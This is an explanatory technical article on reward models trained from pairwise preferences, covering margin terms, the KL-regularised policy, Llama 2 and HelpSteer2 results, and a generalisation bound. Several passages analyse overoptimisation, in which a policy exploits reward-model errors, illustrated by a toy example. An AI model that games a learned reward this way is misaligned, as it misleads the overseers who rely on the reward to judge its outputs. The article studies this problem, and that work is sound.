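# Reward models trained with preference margins: what theory guarantees, and where the guarantees stop once a policy is trained against them

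## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what "margin" means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person, or sometimes another AI system, has marked the better one. They then train a language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

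Some training recipes also require the preferred answer to score higher by a set amount, called a margin, in the hope that the reward model will order new pairs of answers more reliably. Even if it does, the new pairs in question are usually much like the labelled ones. A language model trained against the reward model soon writes other kinds of answers, and this shift causes most of the difficulty in the theory.

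### From comparisons to a trained policy

People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as a main reason for collecting comparisons. One of its examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people in 75 countries. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date, and the participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

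The standard pipeline, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the answer into one number. During reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the "policy") writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

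By 2026, pairwise reward models shared this work with other sources of reward. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon recipe in which automatic checks reward mathematics and code, and a language model grades instruction-following against a rubric. The recipe uses a pairwise reward model only in the last of its eight stages, to judge open-ended quality that no program can verify. They put it last because a learned reward is especially easy to game. Developers can do without a reward model when a program can check the response to every prompt. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained this way.

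### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from choices to scores, the usual route is an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every answer y to a prompt x has a true reward R(x, y), which nobody observes. A labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the labeller is as likely to choose one answer as the other. If they differ by 1, the labeller has a 73% chance of choosing the answer with the higher reward. That chance rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 99.3% for a difference of 5. The difference in reward therefore has definite units, the log-odds of the labeller's choice.

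The reward model has its own learned reward, r(x, y), and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison that means lowering the logistic loss,

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows but never reaches zero, so if every labeller chooses the same answer, training keeps pushing the scores apart, though ever more weakly. Disagreement between labellers limits the gap. If 88% choose y₁ and 12% choose y₂, the average loss is lowest when y₁ scores 2 higher than y₂, because σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

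Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising the logistic loss recovers the true preference probabilities if some set of scores can produce them. No scores can produce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), so training finds the closest fit on average over the pairs in the data. Even when such scores exist, the theorem guarantees recovery only for pairs that appear in the data.

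The loss depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, since (r₁ + 100) − (r₂ + 100) = r₁ − r₂. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies, and it may lie in a different place for every prompt. Chang and colleagues scored three public datasets with one open reward model. In HH-RLHF, a collection of short dialogues, the preferred answers averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. In Arena Human Preference, even the rejected answers averaged 12.08. These averages don't show that Arena's rejected answers are better than HH-RLHF's preferred ones, and Chang and colleagues warn against reading them that way.

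### What the KL penalty does to the policy

Training a policy against the reward model means looking for the policy π that maximises

average learned reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

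Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability reweighted exponentially in its reward. For any policy, the objective on a given prompt equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between that policy and the one in the formula. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the policy in the formula maximizes the objective.

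Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the answers' probabilities here either, because it multiplies every answer's weight and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

The size of the reward difference can greatly change the best policy. Take two answers that the reference policy gives equally often, with learned rewards that differ by 2. At β = 1 the best policy favours the higher-scoring answer by about 7 to 1. At β = 0.5 the odds are about 55 to 1, and at β = 0.1 they are in the hundreds of millions. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair in the same order and still produce very different policies. In practice nobody computes the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Developers instead use reinforcement learning to move the policy towards the solution step by step, and they often stop well short of it.

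Rafailov and colleagues also solved the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of every comparison, and the first term can replace the learned reward in the logistic loss. The resulting method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy still defines an implicit reward. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, for example, the answer's implicit reward is β log 10, or about 2.3β. Results about reward models therefore often have a counterpart for DPO.

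### What "margin" refers to

The word has at least three uses in this literature, and they are easy to run together. Lambert uses "reward margin" for the distance between the scores that a model gives to the chosen and the rejected answer, and elsewhere in the same book "margin" is a number that developers subtract inside the loss. In Pukdee and colleagues the "pairwise margin" belongs to the target reward and the data, and the loss has nothing to do with it. Separate names help:

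- The *reward gap* is the difference between the learned rewards of two answers to one prompt. It changes with every training step.
- The *true gap* is the same difference under the true reward. It determines how clear-cut the label is, and no training choice affects it.
- The *margin term* is a number m that developers choose and subtract from the reward gap during training, so that the loss becomes −log σ(reward gap − m).

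Meta's Llama 2 is the best-known model to have used a margin term. The term suits data in which people record both which answer they prefer and how much better it is. In Lambert's example, the chosen answer is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, so m = 5 − 2 = 3. Meta dropped the term in Llama 3 after seeing the improvement from it shrink with scale.

The question about the South African president illustrates all three, using invented numbers. If the true gap between the Ramaphosa answer and the Zuma answer is 2, about 88 in 100 labellers would choose Ramaphosa. Partway through training, the reward model scores the answers 0.7 and −0.8. The reward gap is therefore 1.5, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 82%, so the model ranks the answers correctly but slightly underestimates the preference. The ordinary logistic loss for the pair is 0.20. With Lambert's margin term of 3, the loss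 is computed on 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 and rises to 1.70, the same loss the model would get without a margin if it scored the Zuma answer 1.5 higher. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training pushes the scores apart, rises from 0.18 to 0.82.

That example also mixes units. The true gap of 2 is in log-odds, while the 3 is a difference between points on a rating scale, and a rating point need not equal one unit of log-odds. The margin term is used only to train the reward model, so it affects the policy only through the learned scores.

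### Where the answers come from

Any claim about how good a reward model is must specify a distribution of prompts and answers. The *comparison distribution* describes the labelled data. Pukdee and colleagues define it as how often each pair of answers appears for each prompt, regardless of which answer won. The *test distribution* is the source of the pairs developers use to check the finished model. In the simplest case, these pairs are a random slice of the labelled data kept out of training, so they have the same distribution as the training data. Public benchmarks draw on other material. The *policy distribution* consists of prompts together with the answers the policy currently writes to them.

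Only the policy distribution changes while the policy trains. The labelled pairs and the test pairs are already collected, and the standard pipeline adds no more. At the first step the policy is identical to the reference policy, so if developers sampled the labelled pairs from that same model, the reward model starts by scoring answers like those it was trained on. Often, though, the pairs come from somewhere else. The Rufus-Air team, for example, used an off-the-shelf reward model to score their own policy's answers. When they tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with more complex instructions, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. They attributed this to the reward model's trouble with scoring such prompts reliably, which is plausible, but they ran no test to isolate the cause.

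A made-up example shows how far the policy's distribution can shift. The reference policy answers a prompt with A or B, about half the time each, and with C once in a thousand. The true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 6, an easy mistake to make when C appears in only about one comparison in 250. With these scores and β = 0.5, the formula for the best policy gives C a probability of 97.5%. The labelled data had almost no *coverage* of this policy, meaning that they included very few examples of the answers it mostly produces.

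### Accuracy, reward error and regret

The same toy case shows how three ways of grading a reward model differ. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. If two different answers are sampled from the reference policy, this model misorders them only if one is C, so its accuracy is 99.6%. *Squared reward error* is the average squared difference between the model's reward gap for two answers and the true gap. It compares gaps because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. The model's gap is off by 9 for any pair containing C, a squared error of 81, but such pairs are so rare that the average is about 0.32.

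*Regret* is the true reward of the best policy minus the true reward of the trained policy. Here the best policy always answers A and has a true reward of 1. The trained policy's true reward is about −2.9, so its regret is about 3.9, and it does far worse than the untrained reference policy, whose true reward is 0.5. (Some theorems instead compare against the best policy under the same KL penalty.) With a stronger penalty of β = 2, the trained policy's true reward is 0.57, slightly higher than the reference policy's. As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called *overoptimisation*.

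Accuracy doesn't reflect how large a mistake is. Squared error does, but it weights each mistake by how often the pair occurs in the comparisons, while regret depends on how often the trained policy gives the answer. Liu and colleagues point out that optimisation can concentrate on the answers where the reward model's error is large, so held-out accuracy alone cannot guarantee a good policy. Of the three measures, developers can measure only accuracy directly, because squared error and regret require the true reward. Even accuracy is measured against noisy labels, so on pairs with a true reward gap of 2, a perfect reward model would agree with only 88% of the labels.

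Theorems about these quantities usually hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is a small number such as 0.05. The probability is over the random draw of the training data. If a developer repeatedly collected a fresh set of comparisons and trained a new reward model on it, a bound with δ = 0.05 would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. A developer who has done this only once cannot tell whether their model is one of the exceptions. In a bound such as "with probability at least 95%, the model misorders at most 10% of pairs", the 10% is the limit on the model's error rate, and the 95% is the minimum share of datasets for which that limit holds. Choosing a smaller δ usually weakens the bound only slightly, because δ typically enters through log(1/δ), which rises only from 3.0 to 6.9 as δ falls from 5% to 0.1%. But the 10% applies to pairs drawn from the comparison distribution,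 and no choice of δ extends the bound to the answers of a policy that has moved away from that distribution.

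## What a margin term in the training loss changes

### Llama 2's margins and what they gained

*Llama 2* (2023) set the size of the margin m from a rating that annotators added to each choice. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model and had to pick one. They then rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta tried a small and a large scale for the margin and compared both with the loss without a margin on held-out helpfulness comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ordered correctly, with the margins for the four ratings in brackets.

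| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gains are small. The largest is 1.6 points, on the clearest pairs with the large margins, but the large margins did slightly worse than no margin on the closest pairs. Meta accepted this trade because it considered accuracy on clearly different answers the most important for improving the chat model. Its table has no error bars. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches of annotations, so the test set probably had at most 14,000 pairs. The sampling error on an accuracy of 63% would then be at least 0.4 points, about the size of the average gain. Meta tested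 all three models on the same pairs, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than that error suggests.

The margins also pushed the reward model's scores on the test answers towards the extremes and split them into two clusters, more sharply with the large margins. Meta warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which it used) can be sensitive to a change like this.

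### Weighting a pair instead of shifting its gap

According to Lambert, the margin loss never became standard practice. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several losses and found that the plain Bradley–Terry loss gave the best balance across categories. Researchers who still use margins have looked for ways to set them without annotator ratings. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) takes them from GPT-4 or from the average gap in the training batch, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers them from comparisons of preferences.

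There is also a different way to use the ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected about 7,000 comparisons at Nvidia in which annotators rated the winner as slightly better (m = 1), better (2) or much better (3). They trained one reward model with the plain loss, one with Meta's margin loss and one with a new loss that they called scaled Bradley–Terry:

loss = −m × log σ(reward gap).

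Here m multiplies the loss and leaves the gap alone. A pair rated 3 counts as if it appeared three times in the data.

Wang and colleagues argue for their loss by comparing loss values. Suppose annotators rated an answer much better and the model already scores it 1 higher. The margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94, and they worry that such a high loss on a correct prediction could drive the model away from it. That worry seems misplaced, at least for the pair itself. Training follows the slope of the loss, and the margin loss always slopes towards a wider gap. It could harm a correct prediction only indirectly, by spending the network's capacity on pairs that are already in order. The slopes for a pair with m = 3 show where the losses really differ:

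| Current reward gap | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly misordered) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 (correct by a wide gap) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Wang and colleagues worried about pairs that the model badly misranks. On those pairs, the margin loss is barely steeper than the plain loss because its slope can't exceed 1, while the scaled loss is three times as steep as the plain loss. The margin loss stands out on pairs the model already ranks correctly, because it keeps pushing their scores apart.

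On RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5 and the scaled loss 92.7. Compared with the plain loss, the margin loss scored four points higher in safety and three points lower in reasoning. Wang and colleagues also applied all three losses to a better starting model, which already predicted helpfulness ratings and scored 93.0. The plain loss ended at 92.7, the margin loss at 93.0 and the scaled loss at 93.7. The scaled loss scored highest both times, but they picked checkpoints by RewardBench score, so part of its lead could be luck in the selection. When they used the three losses in DPO, the resulting policies scored too close together to separate on the two benchmarks with reported error ranges.

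### The gap that a margin term asks for

What does the margin loss do to the scores when labellers disagree? Take two answers, A and B, and suppose that a share p of the labels favours A. Let g be the reward gap in A's favour, and let every label carry the same margin m. A label for B makes B the winner, so its gap is −g, and the average loss is

−p log σ(g − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−g − m).

Setting the slope to zero gives p σ(m − g) = (1 − p) σ(m + g). With z = exp(g) and a = exp(m), this becomes a quadratic equation:

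(1 − p)z² + a(1 − 2p)z − p = 0.

Without a margin, a = 1 and the positive solution is z = p/(1 − p), so the best gap equals the log-odds of the labels, as in the Bradley–Terry model. With m = 1, the best gap rises from 1.39 to 2.15 for p = 0.8, and from 0.41 to 0.73 for p = 0.6. It is still zero for an even split and grows with the size of the majority. A constant margin therefore does no harm here if developers care only about the order of two answers.

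With a margin, applying the sigmoid to the score gap no longer recovers the preference probability. When m = 1 and 80% of the labels favour A, the fitted gap is 2.15, which the sigmoid converts to a 90% preference. The margin also stretches gaps unevenly. It multiplies the gap for a nearly even pair by (1 + e^m)/2, which is 1.86 when m = 1, but adds close to m for a nearly unanimous pair, a proportionally small change. No single rescaling of the scores can undo both effects.

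This unevenness makes the best gaps inconsistent when three answers are compared. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so under Bradley–Terry they are 6 to 1 for A over C, a share of 6/7. Without a margin, the best gaps for the first two pairs are log 4 and log 1.5, which sum to log 6 (about 1.79), the best gap for A over C. With m = 1, the best gap for A over C is 2.64, but the other two sum to 2.89. A reward model gives each answer one number, so its gaps have to add up, and it can't match all three best gaps.

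With a margin term in the loss, no single set of scores for responses A, B and C is optimal for all three pairs, so the reward model has to compromise, and the compromise depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best scores put A 2.08 above B and B 0.67 above C. If the data contain only the A–B and B–C pairs, those gaps are 2.15 and 0.73. In plain Bradley–Terry training, the best scores don't depend on the mix of pairs in this way when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

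In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analyse data without any such conflict. With that kind of data, a margin term has a different and less lasting effect.

Where labellers do disagree, margins that vary with the rating can reverse the majority's order. Suppose 60% of labellers mark A as negligibly better and 40% mark B as significantly better. With Llama 2's large margins of 0 and 3, the scores that minimise the loss put B 0.48 above A. With the small margins of 0 and 1, A stays ahead by 0.03. The scaled loss can also reverse the order. If 60% call A slightly better and 40% call B much better, weights of 1 and 3 give B twice A's total weight and put it 0.69 ahead. The reward model then no longer predicts which answer most people would choose, though a developer may want this if strong preferences should count for more.

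Strength ratings are also noisy. The annotators in Wang and colleagues' project agreed only moderately on which response was better and by how much, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Discarding outlying ratings and near-ties raised the kappa to 0.88.

### When the model can fit every comparison

When the preference labels never disagree, no finite reward gap minimizes the loss, with or without a margin. The remaining question is which direction the model moves in as training keeps widening the gaps.

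A linear reward model is simple enough that we can work out exactly what a margin term changes. It scores each answer as r = w·φ, where φ is the answer's list of features and w holds the weights to be learned. The reward gap in each comparison is w·d, where d is the winner's features minus the loser's. The data are *separable* if some w makes every gap positive. Soudry and colleagues study this same setting, also without an intercept, which isn't needed here because a constant added to both scores cancels.

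Once a pair's gap is well above m, its margin loss is close to

exp(m) × exp(−gap).

When the gap is large, the plain loss is close to exp(−gap), so a margin of m acts as a weight of about exp(m). A pair with m = 3 then counts about 20 times as much as a pair with the same gap and no margin, and a pair with m = 1 counts about 2.7 times as much. The weight is smaller at smaller gaps. When both gaps are zero, the gradient from the pair with m = 3 is only 1.9 times as large as the gradient from the pair with no margin. When both gaps are 3, the ratio is 10.5, and it approaches 20 only at larger gaps.

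A twentyfold weight sounds as if it should leave a lasting mark on the model. In the linear case it doesn't. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step drives the length of w to infinity, while its direction settles on the largest-margin separator. "Margin" has yet another meaning here. The largest-margin separator is the direction that makes the smallest reward gap in the data as large as possible for a given length of w. Their theorem describes the weights after t steps as

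w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The reason is that each pair pulls on w with a force proportional to exp(−gap). As the gaps grow, the pairs with the smallest gaps come to outweigh all the others, so the direction ends up depending on them alone.

Adding margin terms doesn't change the limiting direction of w if the difference vectors are linearly independent, as they usually are when there are more features than pairs. In that case, some fixed vector v satisfies v·d = m for every pair, so the shifted gap w·d − m equals (w − v)·d. Training with margins from a starting point w₀ therefore follows the same path as plain training from w₀ − v, translated by v. The theorem holds for any starting point, and adding a fixed v doesn't change the limiting direction of a vector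 whose length goes to infinity. When no such v exists, the weighting argument suggests the same result. Byrd and Lipton (2018) observe in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the largest-margin solution depends only on where the data points lie, so reweighting them can't change it.

A small example with two comparisons shows how long the margin's influence can last. Each comparison depends on its own feature, with d = (1, 0) for the first and d = (0, 1) for the second. The first has a margin of m = 3 and the second has none. Both weights start at zero, the steps are very small, and t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

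| t | Gap of the pair with m = 3 | Gap of the pair with m = 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 13.8 | 1.2 |

The difference between the first pair's gap and the second's approaches 3, the first pair's margin, while both gaps keep growing with log t. Their ratio approaches 1, but it wouldn't fall to 1.1 until t reached about ten trillion.

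In the meantime, the margin can determine how the model orders new answers. Suppose answer E has 1 unit more of the first feature than answer F and 1.5 units less of the second. Plain training always puts F ahead because its two weights stay equal. With the margin, E is about 0.7 ahead at t = 100, but F overtakes it at around t = 400 and stays ahead.

Under the theorem, for almost every dataset, the distance to the limiting direction after t training steps shrinks like 1/log t. Halving that distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so a model can have a tiny training loss and still be far from the limiting direction.

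In practice, reward model training stops much earlier. Meta found that longer training could overfit, so it trained for one pass over the data, and Wang and colleagues did the same for the same reason. Wang and colleagues had 6,766 training pairs in batches of 128, so their run lasted about 53 steps. At that stage many pairs still have small or negative gaps, and the factor of 20 applies to few of them. The limit theorem is a good reason not to expect a permanent change from a margin term, but it is little help in predicting what the term does in a run of 53 steps.

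### How much of this carries over to deep networks

The linear result extends partly to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. *Position* (2026) summarises work by Lyu and Li, who found that training pushes these networks towards large margins too and saw the margin grow in image classifiers. But a deep network may have several locally optimal directions, and a margin term that matters early in training could influence which one the network approaches. The linear theorem can't rule that out. Also, the language models behind reward models aren't exactly homogeneous.

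Experiments with weights give more direct evidence. Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class more heavily than the other by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network called dogs. By 1,000 epochs, when the network had separated the training images, the effect had nearly vanished. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. They found the same pattern with the Adam optimiser and when fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

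A margin of 3 corresponds to a weight of 20, well inside the range they tried. However, they weighted whole classes and never used a margin term or preference data, so their result applies here only by analogy. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) gives a theory that fits their result, in which weights on separable data change how fast a linear model converges. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the fading effect in a small project. When a linear model could not separate the data, the weights' influence depended on whether the model had the right form. Preference data are usually not separable, because people disagree.

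Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The linear argument may explain why. An L2 penalty stops w from growing without limit, so a fixed shift in the gaps never becomes negligible. Because the penalty also pulls the weights towards zero, training from w₀ no longer matches training from w₀ − v. The choice of optimiser can matter for a separate reason. Soudry and colleagues stress that adaptive methods such as Adam change the direction in which training moves the weights, even without a margin term.

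### Wider gaps and the KL penalty

The KL-regularised policy weights each answer by exp(r/β). If a margin term multiplied every reward gap by the same number c, the policy would weight answers by exp(cr/β), just as it would with the original rewards and a KL penalty of β/c. Doubling every gap therefore has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. The policy moves further from the reference, even though the reward model still ranks the answers in the same order.

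For the pair on which 80% of labellers agree, the plain loss gives a reward gap of 1.39. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the best policy then favours the better answer by 16 to 1. Adding a margin of m = 1 raises the gap to 2.15 and the odds to 74 to 1. Raising β to 0.78 brings the odds back to 16 to 1, but it doesn't quite restore the odds for other pairs, because the margin stretches gaps unevenly. For the 60% pair, the odds are 2.25 to 1 under the plain loss at β = 0.5, and 2.6 to 1 with the margin at β = 0.78.

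When two reward models are compared at the same β, a difference in scale can therefore look like a difference in quality. Tuning β separately for each model removes most of the problem. So does normalising the rewards by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, which cancels any factor that multiplies all the scores. *Llama 2* reports normalising rewards this way before applying the KL penalty, with β at 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

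Normalisation cancels less of the increase when only the gaps within each prompt have grown. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of each prompt, so scores also vary between prompts in ways the labels don't determine. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts and 2 between them, and a margin term doubles only the spread within prompts. After normalising over a batch of many prompts, the gaps are still 1.6 times as wide as they would be without the margin term. Normalisation also can't undo a change in the shape of the distribution, such as the two clusters that Meta saw.

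Best-of-N selection doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so multiplying all the scores by a positive number never changes the choice. A margin term can affect it only by changing which answer comes first. Meta used this method, followed by fine-tuning on the selected answers, for the early versions of Llama 2-Chat, and added PPO later. The reward for the PPO stage also contained a rule that depends on scale. If the safety model's score for an answer, which ranged from 0 to 1, fell below 0.15, it replaced the helpfulness score. Stretching the safety scores before converting them to that range would move some answers across the threshold without changing their order.

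## A generalisation bound for reward models trained with margins

In an appendix to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the errors of a linear reward model. The bound is the most direct theoretical support for the idea that margins help a reward model on new pairs, and it allows a different margin for every pair, as in Llama 2.

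### The bound, term by term

As before, a linear model with weights w gives a pair the reward gap w·d, where d is the difference in features. Suppose there are n training pairs, and pair i has the difference vector dᵢ and a margin mᵢ greater than zero. None of the vectors dᵢ is longer than R, and the theorem considers only weight vectors w of length at most Λ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training pairs, every such w satisfies

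share of new pairs misordered ≤ L / log 2 + (2ΛR/n) × √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + √(2 log(2/δ) / n).

L is the average margin loss on the training pairs. A pair whose gap equals its margin has a loss of log 2, so it counts as 1 after dividing by log 2, and a pair with a smaller gap counts as more than 1. The second term, the complexity term, accounts for how easily the model could have fitted the training pairs by chance. The third term is added so that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, it is only 0.027.

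The new pairs need no margins, so nobody has to rate how strong the test preferences are. A pair counts as misordered when the model's ranking differs from the label, so noisy labels add to the model's error here too.

The bound holds for all weight vectors at once, so it covers whichever one training finds. For fixed margins, the last two terms are the same for every w, so the w with the lowest margin loss has the best bound, which is the theoretical case for training with that loss.

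### Rademacher complexity and the proof

A low training loss means little if the model could have fitted any labels. Rademacher complexity measures that flexibility. To define it, we independently give each training pair a sign of +1 or −1 with equal probability, then find the largest average of sign times loss that any model in the class can achieve. The Rademacher complexity is the mean of this maximum over random draws of the signs.

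The signs are random, so a high value means that the class can fit noise. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a class that can produce any pattern of losses can assign 1 to every pair with a plus sign and 0 to every pair with a minus sign, which gives a complexity of 1/2. A class with only one model has a complexity of zero, since its losses can't adapt to the signs.

The proof has five steps:

1. Replace the count of errors with a "ramp" loss, which is 1 when the gap is zero or negative and falls in a straight line to 0 as the gap rises to m. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error count, so a bound on it is enough.
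2. Apply a standard theorem. For losses between 0 and 1, the average on new pairs exceeds the average on the training pairs by at most twice the Rademacher complexity plus the confidence term.
3. Pass from losses to gaps. The ramp has a slope of 1/m, so a small margin makes the loss very sensitive to the gap. A result known as the contraction lemma bounds the complexity of the losses by that of the gaps, with pair i weighted by 1/mᵢ.
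4. Work out that complexity for a linear model. For given signs, the best w points along the sum of the vectors ±dᵢ/mᵢ and scores Λ/n times the length of the sum. The signs are independent, so the cross terms in the squared length cancel on average, and the expected length is at most R√(Σ 1/mᵢ²).
5. Return to the loss that developers actually minimise. The ramp loss is never larger than the margin loss divided by log 2.

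### Large margins, small margins and the size of the weights

With ΛR = 10 and n = 10,000, the complexity term is 0.2 if every margin is 1. If half the margins are 0.1 instead, the term rises to 1.42, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing the term back to 0.2 with the same mix of margins would take 505,000 pairs. Even a single margin of 0.001, with the other 9,999 at 1, raises the term to 2.01. At m = 0 the term is infinite, so the theorem doesn't cover Llama 2's own scales, which gave the closest pairs a margin of 0.

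Larger margins shrink the complexity term but raise the training loss. Suppose that the model gives every training pair a gap of 3:

| Margin on every pair | Margin loss / log 2 | Complexity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.07 |

The best choice is close to 1. With that choice and the confidence term included, the error bound is still 41% for a model that orders all 10,000 training pairs correctly.

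A margin is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. Multiplying w by 10 doesn't change how the model orders any pair, so its true error stays the same. But every gap becomes ten times as wide, and Λ has to be ten times as large to include the rescaled model, so a margin of 10 now gives the same complexity term as a margin of 1 did before. The term depends only on the ratios Λ/mᵢ, so it doesn't improve if a developer triples the margins and the weights triple in response. The margin loss doesn't prevent this, because minimising it on separable data keeps increasing the weights. Their growth has to be limited some other way, such as by weight decay or early stopping.

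The bound gives a better guarantee to models whose reward gaps are wide relative to their weights, however they were trained. It isn't evidence that a margin term produces such gaps better than ordinary training does, because the margins in the formula don't have to be the ones used in the training loss. They have to be positive and come with the independently drawn pairs, so a constant qualifies. A model trained with half its margins at 0.1 can therefore be evaluated with m = 1 throughout, which returns its complexity term to 0.2 but raises its loss term. A model trained without any margin can be evaluated in the same way.

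Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the result extends to neural networks if a suitable measure of the network's complexity replaces Λ. For networks with billions of weights, such measures are usually far too large to give an informative bound. They acknowledge that the linear theorem offers intuition about practical reward models but no direct guarantee.

The complexity term halves with every fourfold increase in n if the margins stay similar. Not every bound in this literature shrinks this way. In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for a reward model that first infers hidden features of the prompt and the answers. The penalty in their bound contains, under a square root, a KL divergence summed over all the training pairs and divided by roughly twice the number of pairs. If each pair contributes 0.02 on average, the penalty levels off at about 0.1 however much data there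 is. If each contributes 2 on average, it levels off at 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

### Asking which preference is stronger

The rest of the paper is about where margins should come from. Ratings are noisy, partly because two annotators who agree on the better answer may use the scale differently. Chittepu and colleagues propose a simpler question, which they call a preference over preferences, where an annotator sees two preferences and picks the stronger one. For example, the annotator might compare a preference for Ramaphosa over Zuma on one prompt with a preference for a tidy summary over a slightly untidy one on another.

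The loss uses the model's reward gap on the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger pair. If the gap is 1.5 on the weaker pair and 2 on the stronger, the loss is −log σ(2 − 1.5). The training code treats the 1.5 as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by getting the weaker pair wrong. The code also limits the margin to between 0 and 10 and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the model, because the loss was unstable without these precautions.

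This procedure doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its margins aren't independent draws, because they depend on a model trained on all the other pairs, and many of them are zero. Chittepu and colleagues used the method with DPO, where the policy starts out identical to the reference policy. Every implicit reward gap is therefore zero at the first step, and so is every margin. Later, a margin is zero whenever the model misorders the weaker pair.

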